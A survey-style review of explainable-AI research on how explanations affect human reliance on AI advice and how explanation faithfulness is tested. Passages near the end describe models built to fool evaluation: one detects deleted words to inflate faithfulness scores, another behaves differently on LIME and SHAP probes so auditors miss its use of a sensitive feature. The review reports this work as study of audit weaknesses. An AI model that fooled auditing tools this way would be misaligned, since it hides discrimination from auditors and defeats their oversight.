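Suppose 10 of the 30 disputed X-rays are blurred. On the blurred ones the radiologist is right in eight and the program in two, while on the 20 clear ones the program is right in 18 and she is right in two. These figures fit the totals in the example. Four scores then describe her performance:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better overall. Here that is the program, with 80.
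- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. She would follow the program on clear images and the radiologist on blurred ones, which gives 60 + 18 + 8 = 86.
- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for someone who has to follow the program exactly as often as the radiologist does, but can choose the best cases for it.
- The last is the radiologist's actual score.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the program too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and her actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the program in the wrong cases.

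| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases in which she follows the program | 20 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Benchmark | 86 | 86 |
| Constrained benchmark | 86 | 82.4 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 0 | 3.6 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 8 | 2.4 |

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here six answers, to put different experiments on one scale.

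Without the explanation, the radiologist follows the program exactly as often as she should, and her whole loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A simple count would show six instances of overreliance, which might lead a designer to warn her against trusting the program, but she needs to learn about blurred images instead. With the explanation, she follows the program too often but scores higher.

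Her discrimination loss fell from 8 to 2.4, although by the earlier comparison her ability to tell good advice from bad did not change. Someone who follows nearly all advice has fewer chances to choose the wrong cases in which to follow it, and someone who always followed the program would have no discrimination loss. The loss is therefore informative only alongside the reliance level.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because participants relied on the system too much. Guo and colleagues also found that participants followed the system somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which suggests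 that lowering people's general trust would have achieved little.

The size of that loss is less certain than its source. When every question is different, researchers cannot observe how often the AI system is right on questions exactly like a given one. The main analysis assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew each question's observed outcome, which brings back some of the hindsight that the method was meant to remove. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate.

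Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from a case and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because she would have extracted everything useful from them herself. Explanations can help only because real people don't reason this way. The benchmark doesn't assume that they do. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes the ideal as a point of comparison for human behavior.

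The benchmark can still show whether an explanation could improve decisions on a task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied it to a doctor's decision about whether to order a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. They scored a biopsy as 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy as 0.5. Perfect use of the available information raised the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without that information. If the gain had been close to zero, testing explanations on doctors would have had little point.

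The 2024 method has limits that its designers acknowledge. It assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI system's, so it does not suit estimates, where they can average the two. Discrimination loss also combines two failures, misjudging the AI system and misjudging oneself. Both the ratios and the benchmark need a correct answer to score against, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that requests for personal and moral advice may not have one.

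### Warranted and unwarranted trust

A person can follow good advice for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues address this by asking what causes trust. They hold that people always trust an AI model to do something in particular, such as give correct diagnoses or not discriminate by race, and they call this a contract. A person trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

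Suppose the radiologist trusts the program because its screens look professional. A well-funded developer may produce both good screens and good predictions, so her trust may never turn out to be misplaced. It is still unwarranted, because she would keep trusting the program even if its predictions got worse. In the terms of *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

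To test how much of people's trust in a model is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring that trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring it again. The more trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted. The result would mean little unless participants had a chance to notice the change. They also need something to lose, since trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it requires risk. That is a problem for much of the existing evidence, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, often on tasks with little at stake for them.

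Warranted trust can come from two sources. Extrinsic trust rests on a model's behavior, much as a patient may trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. A program's error rate at the radiologist's own hospital could support this kind of trust. Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions and to see that the process matches her idea of sound reasoning, so a plausible but unfaithful red outline could not provide it.

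## What experiments with users found

Most of the experiments that formed the HCI view of explanations date from 2018 to 2022. They mostly failed to show that people were better at spotting an AI system's bad advice when they could see why the system gave it. Many researchers had expected this benefit, and later research has tried to explain the failures and find the exceptions.

### Simple models with visible workings

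*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Such a model multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. For example, each bathroom added $350,000. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's estimate. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. With one exception, they chose apartments for which both models gave the same estimate, so that differences in behavior would come from the presentation.

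In the first experiment, participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its estimates no more closely than participants who had the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. Following the model would have improved their own estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than participants were.

The researchers invented the last apartment so that the model would misprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it did not account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms. Participants who could see how the model worked corrected this estimate less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, had the same result.

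In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and showing them the model's workings no longer made them worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting the model. With this information about the apartment, people corrected the model more, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference.

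Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves benefited from seeing how the model worked. They saw that it put a high price on extra bathrooms and used this to design apartments it would misprice. Like auditors, they were looking for cases in which the model would fail, while their participants, like radiologists, were judging one case at a time. The researchers warned that their results came from one model, one task and laypeople, and might differ with experts or other subjects.

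### Teams that do better than either member

In one comparison from the apartment experiments, people's average error was $331,000 without the model and $232,000 with it, while the model's own average error was $200,000. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight earlier results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, and in all eight, people did better with AI help than alone but worse than the AI by itself. For example, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with AI help, but the AI was right 87 percent of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept the AI's answer.

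Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: deciding whether beer or book reviews were positive, and answering law-school admission test questions. They recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Everyone who got help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, meaning its estimated chance of being right. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed the law-school data.

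On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82 percent and the AI system 84 percent. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence scored 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88 percent. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help outscored both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not add a statistically significant improvement on any of them. Explanations may still have helped slightly on the beer reviews, but individual scores there varied by only about five or six points, so with this many participants a benefit of much more than one point is unlikely.

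Poor explanations were not an obvious cause either. For the reviews, one of the researchers highlighted the most convincing phrases by hand, and these highlights did not do significantly better than the automatic ones.

The averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI system was wrong. Most of the system's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing such obvious mistakes.

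The experiment was too short to show how months of experience would change the way people use explanations. Participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews and 16 on the law questions, while a radiologist might use the same program for years and learn which of its explanations to distrust. Participants judging reviews found out after each answer whether they were right, so they had some chance to learn. With more experience, people might become better judges of the system, or they might stop reading the explanations.

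### What people prefer and what helps them

Testing people's decisions is slow, so researchers often ask people to predict an AI system's output or rate how much they trust it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether these substitutes produce the same results as testing decisions. They showed people photographs of meals with a simulated AI system's judgment of whether the fat content was above a certain level. The system was right 75 percent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the system had recognized.

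In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the system's judgment of fat content. They did equally well whether the explanations used photographs or ingredient lists, and 62 percent said they would prefer to use the system with photographs. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 63 percent of those who saw explanations preferred ingredient lists. But when the system was wrong, people gave the right answer 63 percent of the time with photographs and only 48 percent with ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the prediction task alone would have seen no difference in performance, and following the second group's preference would have led to the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

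Explanations raised overall accuracy in this experiment from 68 to 74 percent. This is an exception to the general pattern, but a weak one, because only 19 people received recommendations without explanations, and even with explanations people did no better than the system's own 75 percent. The researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants think harder about the explanations.

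### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prompt that extra thought. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where a checklist or an enforced pause can interrupt a doctor's snap judgment. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognize that ingredient.

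Some of the 199 participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, answer first without help, or wait 30 seconds. The results for finding the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice about the ingredient from 64 to 48 percent. People with no AI system still did far better on the meals where the advice was wrong, and forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that on meals the system got right, people found the ingredient about 72 percent of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 67 percent with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people rely less on the advice without making them much better at telling good advice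 from bad. That might still be worthwhile when missing an AI system's error is much worse than rejecting good advice.

People tended to do worse on the meals the system got wrong when they trusted and liked it more, so designers may have trouble getting users to accept forcing. On the full task of choosing both what to remove and what to put in its place, forcing significantly improved performance when the system was wrong only for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

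No group in the experiment received advice without an explanation, so the experiment compares ways of presenting explained advice but cannot show what the explanations contributed.

The study also gives some support to critics of crowdsourced experiments. Of the 260 people recruited, the researchers excluded 49 because they chose to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate on more than 55 percent of the questions. The others earned $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. Doctors have stronger reasons to be careful than these participants did. The researchers chose food because judges and clinicians are difficult and expensive to recruit. They noted that experts take mental shortcuts too, and that doctors' diagnostic errors often come from bias rather than ignorance. It is therefore plausible that the results apply to experts, but confirming this would require studies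 of experts.

### Studies with professionals

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes one such study at Feedzai, a company that detects fraud in online shopping. Chen and other researchers gave the company's fraud analysts past transactions whose outcomes were known. Some analysts saw only the model's score, while others also saw an explanation from one of three popular methods. Two of these methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions over the score alone. The criticisms about crowd workers and artificial tasks apply much less here because the analysts were professionals working on their usual kind of case.

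Data scientists build and check models, so they are a harder test of the view that expertise solves the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year (*Interpreting Interpretability*, CHI 2020). The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

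Each data scientist had a printed tutorial and one of two explanation tools. Six used a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, so users can plot each effect as a curve. The other five used SHAP on a more complex model. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with the ages, three noticed that two inputs contained the same information, and only one noticed that several job categories were duplicates. Ten recognized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but they hardly needed an explanation tool to recognize this.

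Kaur and colleagues combined these sessions with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants leaned toward deploying models despite noticing suspicious signs, even when the researchers had made the explanations nonsensical. Experienced data scientists did this less.

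Eleven people are too few to estimate rates reliably, and because all of them had a tool, it is unclear whether they would have found fewer faults without one. The misreadings are harder to dismiss. If people who build models for a living misunderstand a chart about a model, a technically correct explanation may still mislead them.

### The cost of checking

Buçinca and her co-authors attributed overreliance largely to mental habit. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that overreliance is closer to a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI system's answer, or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. On this account, people tend to check when checking takes little effort compared with the alternatives, or when they care enough about getting the right answer.

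On this view, earlier experiments had found little because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. In the law-school experiment, people had to read the question and reason about it to judge the AI system's argument, which was most of the work of answering the question.

The researchers tested the idea on 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system, which could explain its answer by highlighting a path. In easy mazes, the explanations did not reduce overreliance. In harder mazes, people followed wrong advice less often with an explanation than without one. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did a larger payment for a correct answer. In a final study, participants placed a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to read.

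These experiments provide stronger evidence than a comparison of different studies could, because they varied the effort required and the rewards while keeping the task the same. But maze solutions are unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether a line runs into a wall, and few decisions in medicine or lending can be checked this way.

### Fok and Weld's verification account

In 2023, Fok and Weld generalized from such results, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI system's answer is correct. Finding a route through a maze may require searching everywhere, but checking a proposed route takes only as long as following it. A person can therefore let the system search, keep its correct routes, and work only on the mazes where it fails. Together, they can then do better than either would alone, even if the system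 is less accurate than the person.

The same form of explanation can let people verify an AI system's answer in one task but not in another. If the system answers a question about where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

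Many explanations describe how a model reached its answer instead of giving evidence for the answer. These can still expose an error if they show the model relied on something absurd, such as a mark outside the lung on a scan. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. A model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, so most errors don't stand out. It can also be right for a bad reason, as with the X-ray classifier and the metal tag, and a person who notices the bad reason may then reject a correct answer. A person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

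They also note that verification has limits. If a highlighted path through a maze runs into a wall, a person can tell that the path is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, because the answer does not exist yet. A person must also know enough about the task to recognize a correct solution.

In support, they list 29 results from earlier experiments and mark which explanations enabled verification. All five that did led to complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI system together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, including two from Bansal and colleagues, but in those cases recommendations with confidence scores had already led to complementary performance without explanations.

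This neat division calls for some caution. Fok and Weld made the judgments about verification themselves, after the experiments' results were known, and both had co-written the study by Bansal and colleagues. The table counts results without weighting them by the size or quality of the study, and it does not combine the measured effects as a meta-analysis would. It would also inherit any publication bias. If journals and conferences favor surprising results, the table may be missing studies in which explanations had an ordinary, modest benefit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the striking findings within a study but does not account for studies that were never published.

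The standard is also strict. The table counts the 2020 experiment on fat content as a failure because people with explanations did not beat the AI system, even though their accuracy rose by six points. The table's 21 negative results therefore do not show that explanations were useless in all 21 cases.

### How well the account fits the experiments

The explanations probably failed to benefit users because they described the model without helping users verify its answers. A user who knows how much a regression model adds to an apartment's price for each bathroom cannot tell from that what a particular apartment is worth, and an analyst who knows which details raised a fraud score cannot tell from them whether someone stole the card.

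The account explains less well why people who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. An explanation that didn't help them check the price could have had no effect, rather than a harmful one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a better account of this result, which is that the numbers drew people's attention away from the apartment.

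The carbohydrate experiment presents a different difficulty. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI system had recognized, below a photograph of the meal. When the system was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which anyone could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph. Checking took fairly little effort, but people who were shown the advice immediately still followed it on most of these meals. Being able to verify an answer is evidently not enough if people have little reason to do it. Vasconcelos and colleagues' version handles this better because it includes the reward for being right as well as the effort of checking. Fok and Weld also allow for motivation, but as an additional factor.

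Another result that Chen and Talwalkar describe is closer to a direct test of the verification account. In a simplified version of matching scientific papers to reviewers, participants chose which of several documents best matched a summary. Highlights from popular explanation methods made people more confident but their choices significantly worse. The researchers then highlighted sentences and phrases that the two texts shared, which improved people's choices over the model's score alone. These highlights did not explain the model, but they made the match easier to check, which is the approach that follows from the verification account.

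On this view, the red outline could help the radiologist even though it is unfaithful. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, but they say faithful explanations may help a person learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time. Their argument covers only decisions on individual cases, and they say explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing.

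### Advice from language models and the evidence since 2023

Language models can now write fluent explanations in ordinary words for almost any answer, but an experiment in Fok and Weld's table gives reason for caution about relying on them. Parrish and colleagues found that written reasons for answers to questions about long documents did not produce complementary performance. Bowman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did find complementary performance in experiments where people could interact with the system about its reasons. Interaction might explain the difference, since people can check a doubtful point more easily if they can ask about it, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Fok and Weld add that interactive explanations take more time and effort and can reinforce people's biases.

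Newer work has not overturned the older pattern. Kaur (2024) summarized studies of practitioners and laypeople as showing that explanation tools do not work as intended, though this summary of earlier studies is not independent confirmation. The small gains in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fit the same pattern. Raees and Papangelis's review showed that studies still have too few expert participants.

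Researchers can respond to that shortage by reserving experts' time for the explanations most likely to help them. Chen and Talwalkar describe training a model to make the decision from the same information that a user would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's decisions, there is less reason to test it on people. At Feedzai, this method's results agreed with the disappointing results from the analysts. However, the method measures the information an explanation contains, and a person may overlook or misread information that a trained model can use.

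Some interpretability researchers now want their work to meet a standard closer to that of HCI. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the field should judge its findings partly by the decisions they make possible, and that researchers should test those decisions instead of suggesting them in a closing paragraph. In the paper's example, a radiologist needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, rather than which pixels affected it.

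When a doctor is treating a single patient, that knowledge has the two problems that Fok and Weld describe. It would help her more in deciding whether to use the program at her hospital at all, and that decision requires a true account of the program.

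## Faithfulness: whether an explanation is true of the model

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg warned that researchers often mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she takes to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because she could base a legal decision on reasons the program never used.

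### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by examining it. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model reached its answer, so they have nothing to compare it with. They can judge only whether it matches their own idea of a good reason. Comparing explanations with reasons people wrote in advance has the same weakness. A model's mistakes also need explaining, and its reasons for them may be unlike any that a person would give.

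Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, but the highlights would misrepresent what had influenced the model.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

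Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests:

- Two models that always give the same answers reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them in the same way.
- A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs is reasoning similarly, so the explanations should also be similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Removing the important parts should therefore change the answer.

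All three are open to doubt. For example, two programs can reach the same answers by different calculations, and words in a sentence often depend on one another.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can almost always find an input for which it is wrong. They wanted researchers to measure whether a method is faithful enough for a particular use. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others. They left designing such a measure to future research.

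### The 2018 sanity checks

If a saliency map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it shows nothing about what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

For the first test, they computed a map for an image using a trained network. They then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing it had learned remained. After each step, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

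For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. If an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

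The basic gradient map, which colors each pixel by its derivative, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses activations in a late layer to highlight broad regions. Guided BackProp, which produces cleaner-looking pictures by discarding negative values as it works backward through the network, failed. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM, also failed. In the first test, the maps from both failing methods stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

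Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the pixel values. In one example, a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomized several parts of the network, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes this conflict between the measurements and the pictures. The bird stays visible because multiplying by the pixel values lets the shapes in the image show through, even when the gradients are random.

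Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained model, yet its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A saliency map that outlines the lungs on an X-ray could therefore look medically sensible whatever the classifier had learned.

### Objections to the sanity checks

Researchers have since extended the checks to other systems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to programs that locate objects in images. Other researchers have questioned whether a failed check always means the method is bad.

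Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only the digit. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too, so the two maps can match even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, here the espresso. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Their evidence is mainly example maps that readers judge by eye, but they designed the tasks, so they knew what a correct map should highlight.

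Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, the test favors noisy maps. Two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common, so they count as a large change, although neither explains anything. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps to explain their good scores. Second, randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the altered network will not respond to it either, and a faithful map should not change there. This second problem does not explain why Guided BackProp failed even when the whole network was random, though Yona and Greenfeld's objection might.

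Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring the regions each one marked as important and measuring the effect on the network's output. Guided BackProp did substantially better than the basic gradient and Integrated Gradients, the opposite of the sanity-check result. So a claim that a method "passed a faithfulness test" means little without the name of the test.

Neither group disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. The checks can still expose a method that ignores the model, if the task is one where the maps should differ. But passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map of random dots would also pass.

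### Deleting the highlighted words

Tests that alter the input are closer to what the auditor did with the metal tag. Suppose a language model reads a written X-ray report and is 0.90 confident that it describes pneumonia. An explanation highlights the words "patchy consolidation in the left lower lobe". A researcher deletes those words and the model's confidence falls to 0.30. She then gives the model only those words, and its confidence is 0.80. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, defined two scores for such cases:

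- **Comprehensiveness** = original confidence − confidence without the highlighted words = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A high score suggests that the highlights include the words that the model needed.
- **Sufficiency gap** = original confidence − confidence with only the highlighted words = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A low score suggests that the highlighted words were nearly enough by themselves.

DeYoung and colleagues call the second score "sufficiency". On film reviews, they found that deleting words LIME ranked highly gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Highlights based on attention, the weights a network uses when combining information from different words, scored 0.129. The attention highlights were more plausible than LIME's, agreeing better with words that people had marked as evidence, but deleting them had less effect on the model's confidence.

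A low comprehensiveness score does not prove that the highlighted words were irrelevant, because the test assumes that each word contributes independently. If the X-ray report mentions the consolidation again in its last line, deleting the first mention may barely change the model's confidence, even though the model uses both.

### Why deletion can mislead

The model learned from complete reports, so the broken text left by deleting words is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may come from the broken text rather than the loss of medical evidence.

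Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrated the problem with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in the training data, so the model's response to it depends largely on chance factors such as the random initial weights. Suppose the model is 0.90 confident that "wonderful" is positive and 0.50 confident that the marker is. The word's importance is the difference, 0.40. If another training run gave 0.80 for the marker, the importance would be 0.10, even though both models had learned the same thing about "wonderful".

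Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by also training models on texts with most of their words randomly removed, so that incomplete text would no longer be unusual. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. This method is little use to an auditor who receives a finished model, because retraining would produce a different model.

A developer could also exploit the problem. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a small program to a model to detect when words had been deleted from a text. The model answered complete texts as usual, but when the highlighted words were missing, the program set the confidence in the original answer to zero. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's accuracy or highlights on ordinary reviews.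 Even random highlights reached 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original model.

The inflated scores are correct in a literal sense, because the altered model's confidence does drop when the words are removed. But they give no information about how the model classifies complete reviews, which is what a user wants explained.

Another approach is to retrain the model on the altered inputs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a method in which researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the result, and measure its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the pixels carried important information, but the explanation describes the original network, not the retrained one.

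The remaining pixels can also reveal the correct answer. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) considers pixels that an explanation counts as evidence against that answer. Remove-and-retrain leaves these pixels in place, and if they overlap the object, the new network can learn to recognize the object from them. A good explanation may then score badly on the test.

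Realistic substitutions, such as DeGrave and colleagues' swaps of side markers between X-rays, avoid some of these difficulties. They work only when a researcher already suspects that the model relies on a particular feature and has a natural replacement for it. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations, but the altered activations may be unusual too.

### When explanations disagree

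Hsia and colleagues note that popular methods often highlight substantially different words in the same text. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* calls such disagreement systematic.

Two explanations can disagree and both be faithful because they measure different things. Suppose a risk score adds five points for each earlier hospital admission and one point for each day of fever. A patient with one admission and ten days of fever scores 15. The gradient is how much one more admission or day of fever would add to the score, which is five points for admissions and one for fever. Multiplying each gradient by her number of admissions or days gives the points each contributed to her score, which is five for admissions and ten for fever. Both results are exactly right about the score, but they rank admissions and fever in opposite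 orders.

When two explanation methods disagree about a neural network, nobody can tell which is right by reading the network's formula. The methods may be measuring different things, or one or both may be wrong. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, the respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques, and eight of the 34 respondents said they had not known which explanation method to choose. Having so many methods available also lets a company choose whichever explanation makes its model look best.

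Developers can manipulate the explanations too. Hsia and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built a classifier that relied on a sensitive feature but kept LIME and SHAP from ranking it as the most important. Both methods probe a model with altered inputs, and the classifier behaved differently on those inputs. An auditor who used these explanations to look for discrimination could miss it.

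### Rudin's case for models that people can understand

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use understandable ones instead. Her argument has four premises:

1. An explanation produced after training only approximates an opaque model. If it matched the model completely, it could replace the model.
2. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which.
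3. In decisions about someone's health or freedom, a false explanation can do serious harm.
4. For many of these decisions, an understandable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one.

She concluded that developers should use such a model where one is available. The risk score that uses admissions and fever shows the appeal of these models, since its formula is also its explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations are approximations but think an approximation may be good enough for some purposes. A hospital or court would find that view hard to apply without a measure of how often the explanation is wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg said the field still lacked one.

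They also warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" doesn't guarantee that it is, so the claim needs testing. Many researchers considered attention inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it. In another design, one part of a model selects words and a second part classifies the text from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as faithful by construction. But if developers train both parts together, the first could select a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The second part would then rely on the punctuation, but the first part would have made the real decision, and the selection wouldn't show how.

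The fourth premise is easier to defend for a score based on a few medical measurements than for a model that processes images or generates text. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer understandable models where they are feasible, but say that nobody knows how to build an understandable large language model. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls for new neural networks that are interpretable by design, rather than a return to traditional simple models.

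### Faithfulness testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no single accepted test of whether an explanation correctly identifies the important parts of an input. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that tests that randomize a model, alter its inputs or retrain it measure different properties, so an explanation method can pass some and fail others. They ask researchers to state exactly what an explanation claims and to choose a test that could prove that claim wrong. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a seminar that worked on reusable experimental designs.

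Some systems add another possible source of error by using a language model to turn the results of explanation methods into a conversation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, warn that this can amplify an unreliable result, because the fluent description may mislead users about what the original model did. They propose a method for verifying such explanations and a benchmark for testing their faithfulness. This problem differs from a language model explaining its own answer, because here it is describing another model.

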